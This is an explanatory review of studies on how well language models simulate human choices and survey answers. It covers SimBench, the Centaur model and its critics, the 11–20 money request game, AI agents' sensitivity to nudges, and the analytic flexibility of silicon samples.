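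Extra reasoning made little difference to scores. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27.77 at its low reasoning setting and 28.99 at its high one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when given 4,000 tokens to reason. Asking for step-by-step thinking lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. Reasoning mattered much more in the experiments on gambles, where models mostly made their own choices, whereas post-trained models in SimBench forecast a group's choices. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes forecasts too rational, but gains on some datasets could also be cancelling losses on others.

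The scores correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, and at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. The researchers conclude that forecasting people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow problem-solving. But they compared only eight models, so the 95 percent interval around 0.48 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

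### Surveys, gambles and disapproved traits

Models did best on questions about opinions, attitudes and self-descriptions. The top score on OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, was about 60. Scores were lower for risky choices and moral dilemmas. Even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on Machiavellianism, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes.

The low scores for gambles are harder to interpret because the human data are noisy. Each gamble in the full dataset has an average of 17 responses, while each OpinionQA question has more than 5,000. If 70 percent of a population would choose one gamble, the observed share in samples of 17 people would typically miss that figure by about nine percentage points. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have an average distance of 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for the uniform guess, and would score only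 about 55. On OpinionQA, sampling noise alone would barely lower its score.

The raw distances also suggest that models are less bad at gambles than their scores imply. Using a regression to adjust for the model and for how divided people were, Hu and colleagues found that distances on gambles were about 0.10 smaller than on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries on which models score well, and nearly as small as on OpinionQA. A small distance can still earn a low score if the uniform guess is also close to people's choices. This doesn't explain the low scores on jokes, where distances were the largest of any dataset.

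The researchers connect the difference between opinions and choices to a "value–action gap", in which a model's stated values don't match its actions. SimBench doesn't test that gap directly. Post-trained models forecast people's responses in both cases, so the difference is between how well they forecast what people say about themselves and how well they forecast what people choose. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found a similar difference in simulations of computer users. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement with published findings about people averaged 65.90 for attitudes and 56.14 for behaviour. Scores varied widely within both categories, with standard deviations of about 20.

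Hu and colleagues attribute models' poor predictions of disapproved traits to post-training, which may discourage models from predicting that people will endorse manipulation or conspiracy theories. GPT-4.1 was an exception on one such dataset, a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, where it scored 61.9, far above its overall average. That dataset has only 22 test cases, all from the same scale, so a model could do well on most of them by correctly guessing the respondents' general attitude. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 predicts disapproved views in general.

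Forecasts also got worse when the prompt named a demographic group. The five best models scored an average of 1.3 to 4.6 points lower than they did for the whole population on the same questions. The loss was about ten points for groups defined by how religious they were, and little more than one for men and women. The usual loss is probably smaller, since the benchmark deliberately uses questions on which groups differ.

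### Where people agree and where they split

Post-training helped most on questions where people largely agreed. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They grouped the questions by the entropy of human responses, scaled so that 1 always means an even split over all the options. On the questions with the most agreement, post-training added up to 40 points. The gain shrank as entropy rose, reached zero at about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 when there are two options) and then became a loss.

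The correlation between entropy and the gain from post-training was −0.942 across averages for groups of questions, which smooth out most of the variation. For individual questions, a regression on entropy, dataset and model explained only 17 percent of the variation in distance, but the two types of model still clearly differed. As answers went from complete agreement to an even split, the distance fell by about 0.25 for base models and rose by about 0.10 for post-trained ones.

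Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a uniform guess is perfect when people split evenly and very wrong when they all agree. Any model that spreads its probability widely will therefore look better on divisive questions, even if it has learned nothing about people. A forecast that gives the majority answer 100 percent does best when people all agree and worst when they split evenly. On a two-option question, the two forecasts are equally far from a 75–25 split, which has an entropy of 0.81, so a crossover near 0.8 is weak evidence that base models have learned how people disagree. Their low overall scores, none above 16, also suggest that many of their predictions were little more informative than uniform guesses.

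Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to training objectives. A base model is penalized heavily for giving little probability to text that occurs, so it learns to spread probability across many possibilities. Preference training rewards concentrating probability on the best answer, as in the sharpening formula that Shapira and colleagues used for the games. But that formula describes the probability of the model's own answers, so it doesn't directly apply to the percentages that post-trained models wrote for a group.

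The researchers used mediation analysis to separate the benefits of post-training from its drawbacks. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate quantity, here the entropy of the model's predictions, and a part that doesn't. They estimated that post-training lowers this entropy by 0.11, holding the dataset, model family and human entropy constant, and that each extra unit of entropy adds 15.60 points to the score. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives a loss of 1.74 points.

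| Effect of post-training on the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Through lower entropy | −1.74 |
| Everything else | +6.46 |
| Total | +4.72 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points to better instruction-following, but that number also includes the effect of switching from token probabilities to stated distributions, which made a large difference whenever they tested it. The estimate of 15.60 is hard to interpret because it assumes that spreading out a prediction helps equally on every question, although it should help where people are divided and hurt where they agree. The signs of the two effects are plausible, but their sizes depend heavily on these choices.

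### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

If ordinary post-training discards human variety, training on human choices might preserve it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 70B on human choices to create Centaur, the model mentioned earlier for its success on new psychology tasks. Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all transcribed into text. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. Only errors in predicting human responses counted in training, so the model didn't learn to reproduce the instructions.

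On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.54, its base model scored 1.21, and the general post-trained version of Llama scored 16.56. The order was different at the smaller size, where Minitaur is the equivalent of Centaur.

| Llama 3.1 version | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.12 | 1.21 |
| General post-training | −0.15 | 16.56 |
| Trained on Psych-101 | 14.50 | 8.54 |

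So training on experiments did almost 15 points better than general post-training at one size and eight points worse at the other. General post-training did best where people agreed, while Centaur and Minitaur, like base models, did better the more people disagreed. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

SimBench prompts also give Centaur less information than its training prompts did. The Psych-101 prompts it was trained on include a person's previous choices, as do the Psych-201 prompts described earlier, while a SimBench prompt contains only one question and a description of a group.

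Chiron, a newer model, learned group distributions more directly. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained it partly on 63 social science experiments. Participants' individual answers are rarely public, so the researchers generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and treatment effects. They then tested Chiron on 15 other studies, measuring effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the spread of answers within a condition. Chiron's average error was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general models.

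Errors that large are possible because d is the difference between conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers, so answers that vary too little inflate it. If two conditions differ by half a point and answers have a standard deviation of one point, d is 0.5. If a model gets the half-point difference right but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 2.5. The comparison covers only 25 effects from eight studies, so the exact errors could change a lot with a different selection.

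### What Centaur's predictions show

Few critics dispute that Centaur predicts people well on experiments like those in its training data. It typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the actual responses of participants it hadn't seen, compared with 56 percent for the Llama base model and 57 percent for specialised psychological models. (These percentages come from converting the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also outperformed Llama when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

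Binz and colleagues argue that a model with this range is a step towards a unified theory of cognition and can guide researchers to better theories. They also had Centaur complete experiments with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. In the horizon task, a choice between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur's average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people. It also explored the less familiar option about as much as people did.

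Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested this ability further and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a model can predict a person's choices well and still simulate that person poorly. Suppose one option gives a reward 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the two rates swap after 50 rounds. Someone who adapts will switch once and otherwise mostly repeat the previous choice. The rule "same as last time" therefore predicts nearly every choice, but a model that used this rule to make its own choices would never adapt to the swap.

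Centaur partly shared this weakness. It predicted choices in this task better than a general post-trained Llama, but when it played by itself, some runs never switched, and Llama's behaviour was closer to the target. The target was a standard learning formula because the researchers had generated the data for this task artificially. In the horizon task, which did use human data, people explored more when they had six choices left than when they had one, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, and a specialised model predicted people's next choices better, even though Centaur could see their earlier ones.

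The two horizon-task results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams summarised behaviour differently, and two players can earn the same average reward while exploring at different times. In the tests by Namazova and colleagues, Centaur did well on the two tasks that resembled its training when the prompt contained the earlier choices of the player it was predicting. It did worse when the prompt contained only its own earlier choices. Its high accuracy on such tasks may therefore depend on the player's earlier choices, which a researcher simulating a new experiment wouldn't have.

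Other critics argue that predicting behaviour doesn't amount to explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to. These results suggest that Centaur lacks the limits on human performance, at least outside the situations it was trained on. *Centaur: A model without a theory* nevertheless calls Psych-101 a valuable resource for training and testing models.

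Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that mechanisms rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could fit such data if they existed, so its success with real data doesn't explain why people behave as they do. This objection doesn't affect Centaur's value for forecasting.

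In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection based on an experiment. They gave other language models information about the structure of one task from Centaur's training, in which people make two linked choices to reach a reward. Without any training on that task, these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. If different systems can fit the same choices, a good fit can't show that any of them works as people do. However, the experiment covers only one task, and Centaur's main achievement is doing well on many.

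A simpler check would also be to give people the text version of the experiments, which Orr and colleagues say nobody has done. Many of the original participants saw pictures and responded under time pressure, while Centaur read a transcript. Testing people on the text first would show how much the change of format alters their choices, before those choices are compared with the model's.

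## Rewording that should not matter and rewording that moves people too

People sometimes change their answers when an experiment's wording or layout changes, so a model that does the same may still be behaving like them. It depends on whether the change is behaviourally relevant, meaning that it measurably shifts the share of people who choose each option. Presenting an option as the default is behaviourally relevant, because many more people then choose it. A typo is an irrelevant rewording, because most people read past it and answer as they would have anyway.

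A model that agrees with people would keep its choices under an irrelevant rewording and change them as people do under a relevant one. It can do either without the other. For example, reversing the order of two gambles changed conversational models' choices but hardly changed people's pooled choices, so that comparison tested only whether the models' choices were stable.

### The 11–20 money request game

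In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game to measure how many steps ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a 20-shekel bonus.

The obvious request is 20, the largest sure amount, and a player who chooses it for that reason is reasoning at level 0. A level-1 player expects the other to request 20 and so requests 19. A level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and so on down to 11. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory.

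| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of reasoning | 6–9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Students (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Nash equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

In equilibrium, every request that players use must pay the same on average. Requesting 20 always pays 20, so requesting 19 must also average 20. This means 19 + 20p = 20, where p is the chance that the other player requests 20, so p is 5 percent. Repeating the step gives the chances of 19, 18, 17 and 16, and the remaining 25 percent is the chance of 15.

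The students played differently. About three-quarters requested 17, 18 or 19, and most of them described one to three steps of undercutting when asked why. Students who requested less often said they had guessed. Against these students, requesting 17, which is three steps down from 20, would have earned 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels on average, more than any other number.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on the game, with 1,000 separate sessions for each. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llamas. Newer models have since replaced all of them. GPT-4's request was 19 every time. Most of the other models' requests were also 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5's covered the whole range and varied more than people's.

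The researchers measured how far the models' choices were from the students' with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their mean. On their scale, identical distributions score 0 and those with no overlap score 0.69. The eight models scored between 0.39 and 0.56. Based on the published percentages, picking a number from 11 to 20 at random would score about 0.14, so every model did much worse than random choice. A model that always requested 17, the students' favourite, would still score 0.33. Much of the distance therefore comes from giving nearly the same answer every time, and the rest from choosing an unpopular one.

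### Roles, languages and dates

Gao and colleagues then changed the prompt without changing the rules. They told the model it was a "rational" or "human" player, or translated the game.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5: average request / divergence | GPT-4: average request / divergence |
|---|---|---|
| English, no role | 15.51 / 0.42 | 19.00 / 0.50 |
| Rational player | 15.26 / 0.53 | 19.00 / 0.50 |
| Human player | 15.27 / 0.53 | 19.00 / 0.50 |
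| Chinese | 17.51 / 0.38 | 19.99 / 0.56 |
| Spanish | 15.11 / 0.62 | 19.15 / 0.45 |
| German | 18.09 / 0.48 | 19.01 / 0.49 |

Telling GPT-3.5 that it was human made its answers less human-like, and had almost the same effect on its average request as telling it to be rational. Both roles also made its answers much less varied. Prompting it in German raised its average request by 2.6 shekels, a difference of more than two levels of reasoning. The roles did not change GPT-4's answers, but prompting it in Chinese changed its request from 19 to 20.

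The table shows that a researcher's choice of prompt can change the result, but not whether people would have ignored the same changes. The study had no human players in the four languages, and populations differ in how they play this game. The 143 people Gao and colleagues recruited in the United States generally reasoned less deeply than the Tel Aviv students. A person told to play rationally might also think for longer.

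A repeat of the experiment avoids this problem because it used exactly the same wording. Claude 3 Sonnet requested 20 almost every time in the original data from early 2024, but 19 almost every time in October, even though the dated version name was the same.

Encouragement had equally irregular effects. Telling the models that the task was very important to the user's career brought Llama 3 8B closer to the students, from 0.39 to 0.22, but moved Llama 3 70B further away, from 0.42 to 0.56. Asking for step-by-step thinking barely changed the answers of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

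### One variant that left people unmoved and one that didn't

Two variants of the original game make a better test because Arad and Rubinstein also gave them to people. In the costless version, requesting 20 still pays 20, but every other number pays a flat 17 plus any bonus, so a player no longer gives up more money by requesting 12 instead of 19. The distribution of people's requests did not change significantly. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 also gets the bonus if the other player requests 11, which makes 20 more attractive as a starting point. More people requested 19 in this version, and players reasoned less deeply overall.

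GPT-4 requested 19 in all three versions. It was as stable as people in the costless version, but people changed their requests in the cycle version. Looking only at the costless version would make GPT-4's fixed answer seem human-like.

In the costless game, GPT-3.5 went from widely scattered requests to requesting 19 every time, while people's requests did not shift. In the cycle game, its requests moved towards 12. Claude 3 Sonnet, like people, requested 19 more often in the cycle game. But it had started from 20, so it reasoned more deeply while people reasoned less deeply.

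However, the human comparison is not very precise. Only 53 students played the costless version, so the researchers could have missed a change of ten percentage points in the share choosing a given number.

The models' written explanations suggest that some failures had little to do with strategic depth. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave 12, 15 or 16 as the most it could earn, and both Claude models sometimes wrote that the bonus went to the player who requested one shekel more than the other. Claude 3 Opus's explanation for choosing 20 cited fairness, among other reasons. GPT-4's explanation for choosing 19 cited avoiding losses, but it chose no lower in the costless version, where going lower cost nothing extra. GPT-4 may therefore not have made the calculation that the label "level-1 reasoner" implies.

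### Examples, training and mixtures of prompts

Showing the models example answers mostly made them answer near those examples. After examples of 18, 19 and 20, GPT-3.5's average request was 17.79. After examples of 11, 12 and 13, it requested 14 every time.

Gao and colleagues also let GPT-4 search the original article, which includes the students' choices. Its divergence fell from 0.50 to 0.13, about the same as picking at random. They then trained GPT-4o on the 108 choices, with reasons they had reconstructed from the article. Its divergence fell to 0.015, which was not statistically distinguishable from a perfect match. GPT-3.5 reached 0.03 after the same kind of training. The researchers tested both models against the same choices they had trained them on, so these results don't show that the models could predict play in a different game. Centaur, which had been trained on many other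 experiments, scored 0.20.

Familiarity with the games may help explain why earlier studies found models more human-like in other games. When the researchers asked for the rules of the beauty contest, a famous game that also measures levels of reasoning, the models gave them correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time. Only Claude 3 Sonnet ever gave the rules of the 11–20 game correctly, in 2.9 percent of attempts.

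There is also evidence that models can predict people in unfamiliar games if researchers choose the prompts carefully. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason at different levels and found the mixture that best fitted the original 11–20 data. They then used that mixture, unchanged, on new games. In four of these, its prediction error was 53 to 73 percent lower than that of GPT-4o without the instructions. In a larger test, 4,500 people played 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320. The mixture assigned their choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

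Prompts without a basis in theory, such as personality types or instructions to pick certain numbers, could match people's choices in one variant but failed in others. Manning and Horton's predictions varied because they used several prompts, each producing a different kind of player. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a single prompt doesn't produce the range of answers people give.

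Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, supports the same conclusion. It tested the 2024 Qwen 2.5 family in 360 combinations of size, temperature, training stage, numerical precision and framing. One game was the beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses average about 37 and cluster at several values. At every temperature, the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4, which is 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice. For most of the other models, a higher temperature only widened the spread around one guess.

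Storing the three-billion-parameter model at four bits per parameter instead of eight lowered its typical guess from about 45 to about 1, although precision had no systematic effect in the study's other game.

In that game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' contributions typically rose slightly. People tend to contribute less when they know a round is the last, but the largest Qwen model contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. It contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end. Teo concludes that models recall a level of reasoning for a type of game instead of working one out as they play. The choices fit that explanation but can't confirm it, and Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round.

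### Nudges in a game of hidden prizes

A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people without removing any options. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares how people and 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, respond to nudges. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths.

Each player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. Players can see what each prize is worth, but not how many of each type a basket holds. Revealing a cell usually deducts two or three points. Suppose prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10. A basket with seven As and three Bs is worth 170 points, or 164 after three reveals at two points each. Choosing a basket at random earns 150 on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

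The default nudge started by offering the player the basket with the most prizes, ignoring their values. This basket was therefore usually a good choice, but the player could decline it. The suggestion nudge recommended a random basket, either before or after the player's first choice, and revealed one of its best cells for free. The highlighting nudge made one randomly chosen row cheaper to reveal.

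| Cue | People who followed it | Models that differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | 94–100% in seven models |
| Early suggestion | 35% | higher in eight models |
| Late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% in many models; 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash; 7% in o3 Mini |
| Highlighted row, most valuable prize | 94% | 24% in GPT-3.5 Turbo; 1% in Claude 3 Haiku |
| Highlighted row, other prize | 57% | 83–100% in eight models |

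GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. GPT-5 Mini accepted it 99 percent of the time, so newer models weren't always closer to people. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges. But with about 170 default trials per model under each type of prompt, a gap of five percentage points could easily go undetected, so these three may not match people exactly.

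Unlike a typo, these cues also have real value, since a highlighted row is cheaper and a suggestion comes with free information. It makes sense to accept fewer late suggestions, because a player who has already searched may have found a better basket, though Cherep and colleagues treat a suggestion's timing as irrelevant to its value.

Blindly following a default earned a high score. People's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points when there was a default, and nearly all models earned between 175 and 179. Judged only by these earnings, the models would look about as good as people, or slightly better. With random suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned between 137 and 166.

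The researchers also tried revealing six cells at the start. These were random, included three extreme values, or included three that a model of human decision-making had identified as most useful. As the information improved, people's earnings rose from 163 to 170 to 175 points, and GPT-5's rose from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini's stayed between 130 and 138, so although it readily accepted defaults, it did not make use of the better information.

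### How models searched, and what changed their behaviour

Models also differed from people in how many cells they revealed before choosing. Cherep and colleagues measured this difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. If 60 percent of people reveal at most four cells but a model does so in only 10 percent of games, the gap at four cells is 0.5.

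The first version of the study, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, covered eight older models and gives more of the individual distances. These are from prompts with only the game's instructions:

| Model | Suggestion experiment | Highlighting experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.98 | 0.89 |

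Claude 3 Haiku searched almost as people did in one experiment and almost completely unlike them in the other. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, and GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose without uncovering any cells. Gemini 1.5 Pro uncovered about as many cells as people did in both experiments, but unlike people, it always started with the highlighted row when another row was more valuable.

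Asking models to think step by step had little effect on most of these distances. In the highlighting experiment, the distance fell from 0.89 to 0.73 for GPT-4o Mini and from 0.98 to 0.97 for Claude 3 Haiku.

Showing models 12 games played by people helped some of them more. In the suggestion experiment, GPT-4o's distance fell to 0.12, no longer significantly different from people's, while most other models' distances stayed between 0.34 and 0.58. But models still responded too strongly to nudges, whether they were given the examples or step-by-step prompts. GPT-4o could learn from the examples to look at about as many cells as people did without learning how much weight to give a suggestion.

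Reasoning settings had a larger effect. At its minimal setting, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults, more than people did. At the medium setting, it accepted fewer than people did, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The effect on highlighting was less consistent. More reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to start with a highlighted row that wasn't the most valuable, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to do so.

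With a default present, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort.

The game is deliberately artificial, so these effects may differ in size on ordinary websites. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents an environment for testing agents' consumer choices, and the 2026 study reports that similar effects can sometimes be large there too.

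### Leading questions and scrambled letters

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an older survey study, tested both kinds of rewording on the same questions. It paired questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel with altered versions, making 2,578 pairs. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times.

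Five alterations used biases that survey researchers had already found in people:

- People tend to agree with a statement put to them.
- They respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow".
- They favour options near the top of a written list.
- Some leave the middle option if "don't know" is also available.
- They move to the mildly positive or negative options if there is no middle one.

Three other alterations added typos, swapped letters or scrambled the middles of words. Earlier research suggested that people could still read text with these errors. No model responded as people do to all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly after at least some of the spelling changes.

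The questions on agreement show the contrast well. The altered version turned a neutral question into a leading one, such as "Wouldn't you agree that...?" A positive number is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the agreeing answer.

| Model | Leading question | Typos | Scrambled middles | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from people | positive | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
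| Llama 2 13B, base | −11.9 | −8.8 | −13.0 | −11.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 7.3 | −4.2 | −8.0 | −6.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 11.1 | −3.8 | −9.7 | −5.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | −9.3 | −22.7 | −11.6 |

Three of these models moved in the human direction when the question was leading. That is weak evidence of a human-like bias if meaningless changes, shown in the last three columns, produce shifts of the same size. Scrambling the letters moved Llama 2 70B slightly more than the leading question did, and it moved GPT-3.5 Turbo four times as much.

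Post-training tended to make the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the wordings that affect people and more sensitive to spelling. Where both the base and chat versions responded significantly to a spelling change, the chat version's shift was larger in 23 of 29 comparisons, and 81 percent larger on average. Model size had no consistent effect. How well a model matched human opinions on the original questions also did not indicate how it would respond to rewording. The two GPT-3.5 models matched those opinions about equally well but responded very differently to the changes.

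Some of the largest shifts may come from how the study measured them. When the wording changed between "forbid" and "not allow", the base Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters moved 60 and 55 points in the opposite direction from people. The measure subtracts how often a model answers "A" to one version from how often it answers "B" to the other, so a model that usually answers "A" gets a large negative number regardless of the question. At least one of the 40 pairs also changed more than the verb, describing voting as a "privilege" in one version and a "fundamental right" in the other.

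Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with trends from earlier research and did not give people the altered questions, so they could check the direction of a shift but not whether its size was human-like. The later nudge experiments allowed both checks because people and models played the same game.

### Why zero sensitivity is the wrong target

A perfectly stable model would agree with people about typos and disagree with them about defaults. Let h₀ and h₁ be the shares of people choosing an option before and after a rewording, and m₀ and m₁ the model's shares. The error in the model's response is

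|(m₁ − m₀) − (h₁ − h₀)|

The second bracket is zero when rewording doesn't change people's choices, so the model's choices should not change either. If people's choices do shift, a model whose choices stay the same has an error equal to the whole human shift. The table applies this to defaults. The "no default" column gives the share choosing the same basket when no basket was marked as the default.

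| Player | No default | Default | Shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 88% | +37 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 99% | +65 | 28 |
| Hypothetical model that accepts every default | 51% | 100% | +49 | 12 |
| Hypothetical model that ignores defaults | 51% | 51% | 0 | 37 |

The model that ignores defaults is further from people than either of the models that overreact, but it would score best on a test that counted every change of answer as a fault. The error here measures only the response to rewording, so a model whose share rose from 20 to 57 percent would have an error of zero despite being 31 points too low both before and after. In the costless version of the 11–20 game, GPT-4 was right not to change its answer, but only 12 percent of students gave that answer in the original game.

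Someone choosing an agent to shop for them may care more about good decisions than human-like ones. Zero sensitivity to defaults is a poor target for that purpose too, because accepting every default earned about 179 points, while people earned 161 without one. An agent would have to follow defaults more than people do to maximise its earnings, so it can't also match people exactly.

Removing nudges from an agent's environment isn't a practical alternative, because every list has an order and many forms have a default. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Manuel Cherep says that attacks on an agent can potentially be detected and removed, but "nudges will always exist."

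Other changes affect models but leave people's decisions largely intact. Frey and Ethayarajh call these "mecha-nudges" in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* and looked for them in more than six million Etsy product listings. If a seller's new wording doesn't change what people buy, a model that agrees with people shouldn't change what it buys either, so the right target for the model's shift is zero, as it is with typos.

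## The same survey simulated under hundreds of configurations

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing at a time, such as a label, a language or a default. Simulating a survey with a language model requires choosing a model, its settings, a prompt format and the personal details to include, and careful researchers could easily choose differently. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated the same 85 people under 252 configurations. The people's scores on two attitude scales correlated at 0.26, while the correlation in the simulations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

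### Silicon samples

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers from simulated people. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Out of One, Many*. They turned some of each real respondent's survey answers into a short text, then had OpenAI's GPT-3 use it to answer a further question. Because each simulated person is based on a real respondent, the sample has the same mix of ages, races and parties as the survey, regardless of who wrote the model's training text.

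GPT-3 predicted votes well. For the 2016 election, it gave respondents an average probability of 0.43 of voting for Donald Trump over Hillary Clinton, and 48 percent of those who voted for either candidate chose Trump. Its predictions matched poorly only for people who leaned towards neither party.

A harder test used twelve questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large political survey. GPT-3 saw a person's other answers and predicted the missing one, with each question taking its turn as the missing one. Argyle and colleagues then checked whether pairs of answers went together as they do among people. They measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other:

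V = √[χ² / (n(k − 1))]

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of options on whichever question has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the answers were unrelated. For party and vote, V was 0.48 among people and 0.37 when GPT-3 supplied the vote. For discussing politics and attending church, V was 0.01 among people and 0.18 when GPT-3 supplied the church attendance. Across all pairs, GPT-3's values were on average only 0.026 lower.

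The distribution of GPT-3's answers was often wrong. Of the simulated respondents, 76 percent were male, compared with 48 percent of the real ones. Of the simulated voters, 52 percent chose neither Trump nor Clinton, compared with 8 percent of real voters. GPT-3 had come close in the vote forecast for the same election, but there the researchers had compared only the two main candidates and used a different prompt. So even in the original study, GPT-3's accuracy depended on the prompt and what the researchers measured.

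### The specification curve

Ordinary data analysis has a similar problem, because researchers must decide which cases to exclude, what to control for and how to define each variable. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed running every reasonable combination of these decisions and publishing all the results. A combination, or specification, is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and isn't nearly the same as another one.

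A two-panel figure shows the results. The upper panel plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and the lower panel marks the decisions behind each one, so readers can see which decisions go with high or low estimates. Simonsohn and colleagues used this method to re-examine a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 specifications, the estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most estimates were positive, but only 37 of those were statistically significant. To test the whole curve at once, they repeatedly shuffled the names among the hurricanes and reran every specification to see what curves chance alone would produce.

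In Cummins's version, each configuration is a specification. The human answer is already known, so the curve shows how far each configuration's answer is from it.

### Eighty-five people and two scales

The 85 people came from a large psychology dataset and had completed both scales and answered questions about themselves. One scale has six statements about whether people get what they deserve, each rated from 1 to 6. The other measures gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, each rated from 1 to 10, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

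Cummins used nine models. Five ran at four temperatures and the other four at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes 28 combinations. Cummins ran each combination with three amounts of personal information (none, age and gender only, or a fuller profile that included education, income and politics) and three ways of asking (every item at once, one scale at a time, or one item at a time). That gives 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

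A good simulation should rank people correctly, reproduce the spread of scores and recover the relationship between the scales. No configuration ranked people well. The correlation between simulated and real scores never exceeded 0.40 for the just-world scale or 0.22 for gut feelings, and was negative in some configurations.

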